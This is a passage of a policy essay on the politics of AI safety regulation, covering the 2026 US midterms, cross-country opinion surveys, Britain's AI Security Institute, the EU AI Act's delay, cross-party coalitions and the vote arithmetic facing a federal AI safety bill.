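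Leading the Future replied that "2028 will show who actually cares", and finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, expects the industry to keep courting both parties.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, separately discusses AI's role in the campaign, its effect on voters and ballot measures, and the consequences for policy. This separation makes it harder to mistake a Democratic victory that had many causes for a policy mandate.

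The two strategies will be easier to compare after an election that goes well for Republicans. Public First would then expect its Republican allies to protect AI safety laws, while a movement that had spent years attacking Republicans over AI money might have few allies in office.

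## Britain, the European Union and opinion across countries

Outside the US, AI safety has mostly avoided becoming one party's cause, but that has not always led to laws. A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and Labour kept it, yet Labour still hasn't introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024. In the European Union, parties from left to right passed the AI Act, but the European Commission later proposed delaying much of it. Both setbacks had little to do with dislike of safety advocates' politics.

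### Concern and trust in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries using Pew surveys from the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 16% were more excited than concerned. Americans and Italians were the most concerned.

| | More concerned than excited % | Trust own country to regulate AI % | Trust the EU % | Trust the US % |
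|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
| Australia | 49 | 65 | 59 | 30 |
| UK | 39 | 57 | 56 | 37 |
| France | 35 | 47 | 47 | 21 |
| Germany | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 |
| India | 19 | 89 | 44 | 64 |
| South Korea | 16 | 55 | 53 | 58 |
| 25-country median | 34 | 55 | 53 | 37 |

People can worry about AI and still trust their country to regulate it. Australians were as concerned as Americans, but 65% trusted Australia to regulate AI effectively.

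Surveys published in 2026 also put the US near the pessimistic end. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* covers 32 countries and finds that people in Canada, Australia and Britain, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited about AI. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. Pew's 44% came from a different question, so the lower figure doesn't show that American trust fell.

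### Left and right outside the US

Poushter and colleagues break down concern by age, sex, education and internet use, but not by ideology. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. The study does report left-right differences in trust, many of them large. In 15 countries, including the US, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the US to regulate AI. The shares were 53% and 15% in Australia, 46% and 29% in Britain, and 41% and 24% in Germany.

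Trust in the EU leaned the other way in some countries. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. The gap was often wide between people who liked a right-wing populist party and those who did not:

| Party | Trust the EU on AI, favourable to the party % | Trust the EU on AI, unfavourable % |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 43 | 78 |
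| Sweden Democrats | 39 | 60 |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32 | 51 |
| Reform UK | 46 | 63 |
| National Rally (France) | 38 | 52 |

These answers probably reflect how people feel about the US and the EU more than how they feel about AI. People who liked the US or the EU in general were also more likely to trust it on AI. In most countries, as in the US, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their own country. A European politician who wanted to turn right-wing voters against AI rules would therefore probably do better to attack the EU than to defend AI.

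### A British institute under two governments

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international AI Safety Summit. Its original remit ranged from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. Technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

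Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

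People disagreed about how much this changed. eWeek called it a significant departure from the original mandate. Critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kyle said in a statement to UK Parliament that the AI Security Institute's name matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start.

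The institute's later work supports what Kyle and Hogarth said about extreme risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute was testing the latest models in October 2026, after working with AI developers and the US government. It also lists loss of control among the dangers from which the government wanted to protect hospitals and utilities. The critics were partly right too, because the institute's public mission no longer included bias.

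When the institute was renamed, it lost little of the work that AI safety advocates cared about most. Labour had no obvious ideological reason to disown research on bias, so the wording was probably meant to reassure other people, perhaps including officials in Washington. The government later increased funding, announcing another £500 million in November 2026 for a package that covered testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

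### What British voters want

British voters want stricter rules than their government has offered. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% of 2,774 adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. As in many American polls, the alternative offered to respondents was unattractive.

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has published some of the few figures by party. In its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 73% of Labour voters and 63% of Conservative voters called AI an important issue for public policy. The gap is modest, and it concerns how important voters think AI is, not which rules they want. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* reports that 74% of the public would give the institute the powers of a regulator. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want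 to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, took that poll as evidence that the public wanted far stricter rules than ministers did.

Voters on both the left and the right in Britain worry about AI. In *UK Compass*, 2024 Labour voters who were leaving the party were more worried about AI than those who were staying. Some of those leaving were moving to the left-wing Greens and others to the right-wing populist Reform UK, depending partly on whether they still trusted the state to act. Labour's supporters were the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*.

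The survey tested several ways of presenting regulation, and only reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform voters. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Bannon's allies had used much the same argument against the American moratorium on state laws. But *UK Compass* is partly a strategy document for campaigners, and its claim that worry about AI is "reshaping the electoral map" goes too far. People who have lost faith in a government tend to be gloomier about many things, so the same discontent could have caused both the worry and the change of party.

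*UK Compass* also found that 18% trusted the British government to control AI, far below the 57% Pew found earlier that year. Pew had asked about trust in "their country", whereas *UK Compass* asked about the government, which had become very unpopular. If the wording explains much of the gap, many Britons may trust a body such as the institute more than they trust ministers.

### Why Britain still has no AI law

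In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, Labour promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them devoted to AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had instead put its AI measures into bills on other subjects. One would let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules.

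Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train an advanced language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the lawyer John Buyers thought the copyright claim overstated the law. The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer that trains on it, but English law doesn't forbid training advanced language models. Copyright law also wouldn't stop foreign companies from training dangerous models abroad and selling them in Britain.

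By December the main reason was access to the most advanced models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose this access if it passed its own law, and he opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty (Constantin (2026), in *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator, which is plausible because the institute depends on companies' cooperation. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company that refused those terms would have to give up its British customers, which would hurt the company as well as Britain.

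Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, wants an international agreement before a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, reporting incidents quickly and letting independent experts check how developers manage risks. The plan answers Reynolds's objection that no country can act alone, but it makes British law depend on other governments, which may never agree.

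None of these reasons involves the politics of AI safety advocates, who had a wide range of supporters in Britain. By December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers from several parties had backed ControlAI's call for rules on advanced AI, California Insider reported. They included Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. A year later Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become normal. Soon afterwards Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. A cause with such varied supporters can still fail if ministers think a law would cut the country off from technology it needs.

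Some legal powers over AI companies may still come through a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In Smith's reading, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers had publicly described their plans for the bill much more cautiously. A clause in a cybersecurity bill attracts less attention than an AI bill, which may suit a government that wants these powers without a public dispute with American companies.

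### How several party families passed the AI Act

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The three large centrist groups (centre-right, social democrat and liberal) had about 420 seats between them, so at least 100 of the votes in favour must have come from other groups.

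The EU AI Act's breadth helped it attract support. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Members of the European Parliament who cared about civil liberties, consumer protection or catastrophic risks each had a reason to support it. Biden's executive order was similarly broad, which gave Republicans more to attack, but no European party had to treat the Act as its opponent's signature policy.

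The hardest fight over advanced models was between national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for their developers and proposed codes of conduct instead. A liberal president led France, a social democrat led Germany and a right-wing nationalist led Italy, so ideology is a poor explanation of their shared position. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. All three governments accepted the final compromise.

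### The push to delay and simplify it

Worry about competitiveness came before the pressure from Washington. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The following summer, executives from dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Complying was also a practical problem because the technical standards companies needed were late.

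American pressure then added to a campaign that had already begun. Vance had criticised European technology rules in his Paris speech, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The timing can't show how much Washington influenced that decision, but European companies and the missing standards gave the Commission other reasons to delay.

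The proposed delay mostly concerned AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to AI safety, had already begun to apply in August 2025. An ideological backlash against AI safety would probably have targeted those duties first. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on which systems should count as high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

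### What more parties change

In a two-party system, a bill can lose half of its potential votes if its association with one ideological camp turns a party against it. The largest group in the European Parliament held about 177 of 705 seats in 2024. If all its members had voted for the AI Act and then switched to voting against it, the Act would still have passed by 346 votes to 223. Such an association therefore loses a bill fewer votes where there are many parties, unless it puts off several of them at once.

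Coalitions also make laws harder to reverse, since a new majority usually includes parties that voted for those laws. That protection has weakened in the EU since the 2024 election, because the centre-right can now form a majority with the parties to its right as well as with the centre. Many supporters of these right-wing parties distrust the EU as a regulator, so they could come to see AI rules as another imposition from Brussels.

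Britain's political system protects AI safety less than the survival of its AI Safety Institute suggests. A British government with a majority can pass or repeal a law without other parties' votes, much as an American president can cancel an executive order. The institute survived a change of government partly because a Conservative prime minister had founded it, but it also put no legal duties on companies. Trump kept the American institute founded under Biden. Both governments kept voluntary testing and have so far declined to make it compulsory, so the burden on companies may matter more than which party started the work.

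## Coalitions across the parties and what they cost

Since 2025, AI safety advocates have tried to widen their support by working with people who agree with them about little else. Famous people on the left and the right have joined them, but they have not yet won a federal law. When senators of both parties tried to write one in September 2026, they disagreed about how strict it should be, and Trump called the danger a hoax.

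### Attempts to broaden the cause

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, spoke about AI at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many staff from the Trump administration. Miller discussed the risk of human extinction only briefly, because he had found that many people thought it too speculative or distant. He spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems multiplying in data centres to mass immigration and wanted a worldwide halt to their development.

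The talk led to interviews with conservative media, including one with a contributor to Bannon's podcast. It also started arguments on LessWrong. Miller had described most American AI developers as liberal atheists and listed rationalists among the followers of a cult. That message suited a new audience but insulted some of the people who had built the cause.

The following month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the country's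 top military officer. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but Congress did not pass a ban.

In March 2026 the institute announced a much longer list of shared aims. Hardin (2026) presented it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* as a declaration by faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn counted 34 principles under five themes, which included keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. According to i-SCOOP, more than 40 organisations signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

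The institute then held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference in Washington, on September 15, 2026. The conference was meant to persuade Congress to work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would join Sanders and Bannon there.

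The speakers agreed that AI companies had too much power but proposed different remedies. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Sanders were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. Lori Trahan promoted the milder FRONTIER Act as a start. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) found enthusiasm for taking on the industry but no clear route to concrete action. The next day Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Warren was already a critic of large companies, so her support did little to widen the coalition. Bannon holds no office and can help only by pressuring Republicans who do.

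A different kind of coalition formed in November 2026 around a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both signed.

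Like those who voted against the moratorium, the signers did not need to agree on a policy. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger and someone who thinks it adds to the danger could both sign. The statement may still help AI safety groups answer the charge that they lobby for Anthropic, but they risk losing the support of a company that pays for much of the election spending on their side.

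### The Senate bill and the House caucus

The most serious attempt at a cross-party law took place in private talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as AI that helps people design biological weapons.

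On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

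*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one argument was over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, who was outside the talks but would have a say in committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. She also opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. Republicans wanted industry to have a larger role. Time was also short because the House planned to meet for only one week before the election.

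Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little enthusiasm for guardrails among Republican leaders. Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted industry to lead. These objections concerned regulation, China and the timetable, so a more conservative group of advocates would have faced all of them too.

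Other cross-party bills were already waiting. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their programme to test advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill requiring a "kill switch". None of the cross-party bills had majority support.

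The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on November 19, could help with that. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, three of them from Utah. The caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, write new ones and arrange briefings after AI incidents. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered the Republican share notable because the White House opposed regulation.

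The caucus's members disagree about a lot. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice", but Casar, who wants to ban the most powerful systems, is a founding member. So are Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Joining the caucus doesn't commit members to vote a particular way, and it is too early to know whether the caucus will change any votes.

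### What each partner wants

The table simplifies, since every group in it has internal disagreements.

| Partner | What it mainly wants | Where its demands conflict with others' |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Protection for jobs and wages, and state laws left in force | Opposes preemption, which AI companies want; construction unions lose work if data-centre bans spread |
| Religious conservatives | Protection for children and family life, and respect for human dignity | Some would accept preemption in return for a federal child-safety law |
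| Populist right | Less power for large technology companies, and jobs for Americans | Opposes preemption; tends to distrust international agreements |
| Progressives | A pause or ban on the most powerful AI, limits on data centres, and less corporate money in elections | Security hawks and AI companies fear that a pause or data-centre ban would help China |
| National security hawks | A lead over China, export controls on chips, and tests for cyber and biological threats | Chipmakers oppose export controls; an international agreement would need China's cooperation |
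| AI companies | One federal standard, and freedom to build data centres | Most other partners oppose broad preemption; many local voters oppose data centres |

Conflict over preemption is the hardest to avoid, because overriding state laws is the main thing a federal law can offer the industry. In September 2026, 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could exceed, while negotiators were considering standards that states could not exceed for some catastrophic risks. Advocates can gain industry support by giving up state powers, but they will struggle to do so without losing labour, progressives and Republican state officials.

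Export controls and international agreements can be compatible. Dario Amodei said he was open to a pause if it was "truly global", could be verified and included China, but he thought this unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). So he wanted to restrict chip exports, improve security at AI laboratories and stop rivals from copying American models by training on their output, so that democracies could slow down without falling behind. But Chinese leaders might see those measures as an attempt to hold China back, and an agreement needs their consent.

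As Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House Democrats and Republicans, urged him to seek closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting. The group also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. That combination could appeal to both China hawks and supporters of a treaty, because it would allow cooperation without depending on China's good behavior.

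Data-centre bans bring in local voters and progressives, and they could slow AI development if enough places adopted them. But they are harder to reconcile with what security hawks want, and a hawk who would support compulsory testing may leave a coalition that also wants to stop construction.

### Whether diverse coalitions win more

In *When Diversity Works* (2019), the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk studied lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions that united different kinds of interests were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that received a lot of public attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure issues.

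Junk's explanation is that politicians can take agreement between business and citizen groups as a sign of broad support, which matters most when voters are watching. But such different groups also find it harder to agree on a position and share the work. On an obscure issue, they still face these difficulties but gain little from their variety.

Geoffrey Lorenz found a similar benefit in Congress. His *Prioritized Interests* covered thousands of bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many industries and causes, but the number of supporters and their campaign donations did not predict whether they would. However, most bills that committees consider never become law.

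Robin Phinney studied lobbying on American social policy, including the welfare reform of the 1990s, for her book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017). She argued that groups representing poor people, which have little money, can gain influence by working with unlikely partners who bring different information and contacts. AI safety groups are richer than most advocates for the poor, but they too have few members and limited access to Republicans.

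None of these studies assigned allies at random. A popular proposal may both attract varied supporters and be more likely to succeed, so a diverse coalition could appear to cause success that is due to the proposal's popularity. Junk and Lorenz also measured diversity by type of interest, not by party. A union and a technology company that both support Democrats would count as diverse, but they might do nothing to reassure a Republican.

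If the European pattern holds for AI, the best coalition depends on the task. A public campaign to ban superintelligence would need Bannon, Sanders and the churches. A clause on testing standards deep inside a defence bill might do better with a few security experts who already agree on the wording. USCAP united companies and environmental groups and still failed, so variety isn't enough even on a prominent issue.

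### What broad support costs

Partners who disagree may settle for weaker or vaguer demands. The superintelligence statement made a drastic demand and still attracted both left and right, so a broad coalition does not always weaken a demand. But the statement left out the hardest details, such as who would decide whether scientists agreed and how anyone would make China comply with the ban. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate were more specific, asking for mandatory government standards and independent audits. Most of them were consumer, progressive or AI safety groups, and the Institute for Family Studies was one of the few from the right. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but specific demands would plausibly drive some partners away.

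Coalition partners also bring unrelated causes. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs, a demand that will not appeal to politicians who benefit from that money. Closely related causes can compete with AI safety for legislators' time. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Child safety is popular in both parties and brings religious conservatives into the coalition, but Congress could pass a child-safety law, tell voters it had dealt with AI, and leave dangerous models unregulated.

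A message that works on a wide audience may be less accurate. Miller told the conservative conference that people who know more about AI generally think catastrophe is more likely. A reader later objected that many people building AI know a lot about it and are not so worried. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risks and safety. The narrower claim is more defensible, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to study its risks.

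Loose wording causes more trouble in a law than in a speech. Casar's ban on systems too powerful to control is easy to understand, but a regulator would need a way to identify such a system before anyone built it. Supporters of a broad ban still have to solve that problem, even though their slogan leaves it out. A computing threshold like SB 53's at least gives regulators a clear test.

Finally, the coalition itself attracts suspicion. Critics have accused EA donors of building a fake grassroots movement on the right. Public filings partly support this kind of charge, because they show how much some organisers depend on a few rich donors. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so it can pay for conferences without a mass membership. The institute says that the gift was unconditional and that Buterin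 has no say in how it spends the money.

A similar question applies to Public First, because election filings don't show where much of its money comes from, and the name of its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, sounds like that of a conservative group. Public First's aim of having defenders in both parties is reasonable, but a Republican voter can't learn from that aim who is paying.

These records do not show that conservative opposition to AI companies is fake. Bannon had a large audience before he signed anything, Blackburn was defending a law that musicians in her state wanted, and Republican voters in many places have opposed data centres. The charge of fakery would be stronger against a new conservative group that had few members and got most of its money from AI safety donors. Such a group could answer it by naming its donors and showing that its supporters also give their own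 time and money.

Political funding can draw suspicion from the right even when it is openly disclosed. When Amodei said he would campaign for strong AI rules, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. Newsweek quoted his doubt that Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". An AI company can bring money and expertise to a coalition, but its involvement also makes this objection more believable.

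### The case for relying on one party

Some advocates would prefer the support of one committed party to that of a broad coalition. They can point out that cross-party bills often don't get a vote, because neither party's leaders treat them as a priority. A party that has promised its voters an AI law has a stronger reason to spend scarce legislative time on it.

Obama's health care law is the best precedent. It passed in 2010 without a Republican vote on final passage in either chamber. Seven years later Republicans held the presidency and Congress, but the Senate rejected repeal by 51 votes to 49. Three Republicans joined every Democrat in voting no, partly because millions of people would have lost insurance. A law that only one party supported can therefore survive a change of government if enough people depend on it.

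Working with a single party can also avoid some of the concessions a coalition requires. Democrats would not have to give up state laws to satisfy Cruz, or weaken testing to satisfy senators who want industry to regulate itself. Labour unions, consumer groups and many progressives already work with the party, so an alliance with Democrats would extend beyond the AI safety movement's usual supporters.

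Some Democrats would apparently welcome the role. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in December that the party was turning to the gravest dangers. In October, a progressive group had warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Smalley cites midterm polling in which 43% trusted neither party to manage AI, so a party that acted first might win voters' confidence.

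This is a strong argument, but health care is an imperfect comparison. Families notice when they lose insurance, but people never see the disasters that a successful AI safety law prevents, while companies notice the law's costs every year. Such a law might last longer if companies came to prefer a stable federal rule, as CFC producers did, but that is a reason to win over industry, not to rely on one party.

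A party may also adopt an issue without adopting the advocates' version of it. Democrats won votes by talking about electricity bills and corporate power. They could keep their promises by taxing data centres, without ever requiring anyone to test whether a model could help make biological weapons. They also disagree among themselves. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of the party's work, although some Democrats disliked its override of state laws.

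### The votes in 2027 and 2028

The health care law also had a president who wanted to sign it. Democrats will not have one before January 2029. Their exact strength in the new Congress matters less than this, but the reported gains allow a cautious calculation. A gain of seven would give them 54 Senate seats, and a gain of 40 about 255 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill and every member voted, they would need this many Republicans:

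| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 255 | 0 |
| End debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Pass a budget bill in the Senate | 51 | 54 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 255 | 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |

Winning over six Republican senators is possible. Hawley already has an AI testing bill, and Blackburn and others have resisted the industry before. But six would be enough to end debate only if Democrats stayed united. If five Democrats opposed a strict bill because of jobs or donations, its supporters would need 11 Republicans to end debate and 18 to override a veto.

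Democrats could use the budget procedure to avoid the 60-vote rule and fund government testing or tax computing power, because those measures involve money. They probably could not use it to make companies test their models. Trump could also veto the budget bill, and abolishing the 60-vote rule would not remove his veto.

Overriding a veto in the House would take the votes of about one in five Republicans. Only eight joined the new caucus, and some of them want a bill that companies can accept. Congress did override Trump's veto of the annual defence bill around New Year 2021, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He had objected partly because the bill didn't repeal a legal protection for social media companies. But he was about to leave office, and legislators of both parties considered the defence bill essential.

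That episode suggests it would be more practical for advocates to ask both parties to add limited testing requirements to a defence bill, so that Trump would have to reject military funding to stop them. He might not want to stop them, since he set up a voluntary testing scheme himself in June 2026. The requirements would have to look like national security measures, which is easier for tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for a pause.

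Democrats can do other things alone. With a House majority, they can block any federal ban on state AI laws, demand documents from companies and create the select committee that Lieu has proposed to his party's leaders. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Hearings could keep AI in the news and prepare a bill for 2029, when a Democratic president might sign it.

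The choice between the two strategies therefore depends partly on how soon people expect the danger to arrive. Someone who expects AI systems to become uncontrollable before 2029 can't wait for a Democratic president and should accept a weaker law that Republicans will support. People who expect slower progress could reasonably protect state laws for two years and try for a stricter federal law later.
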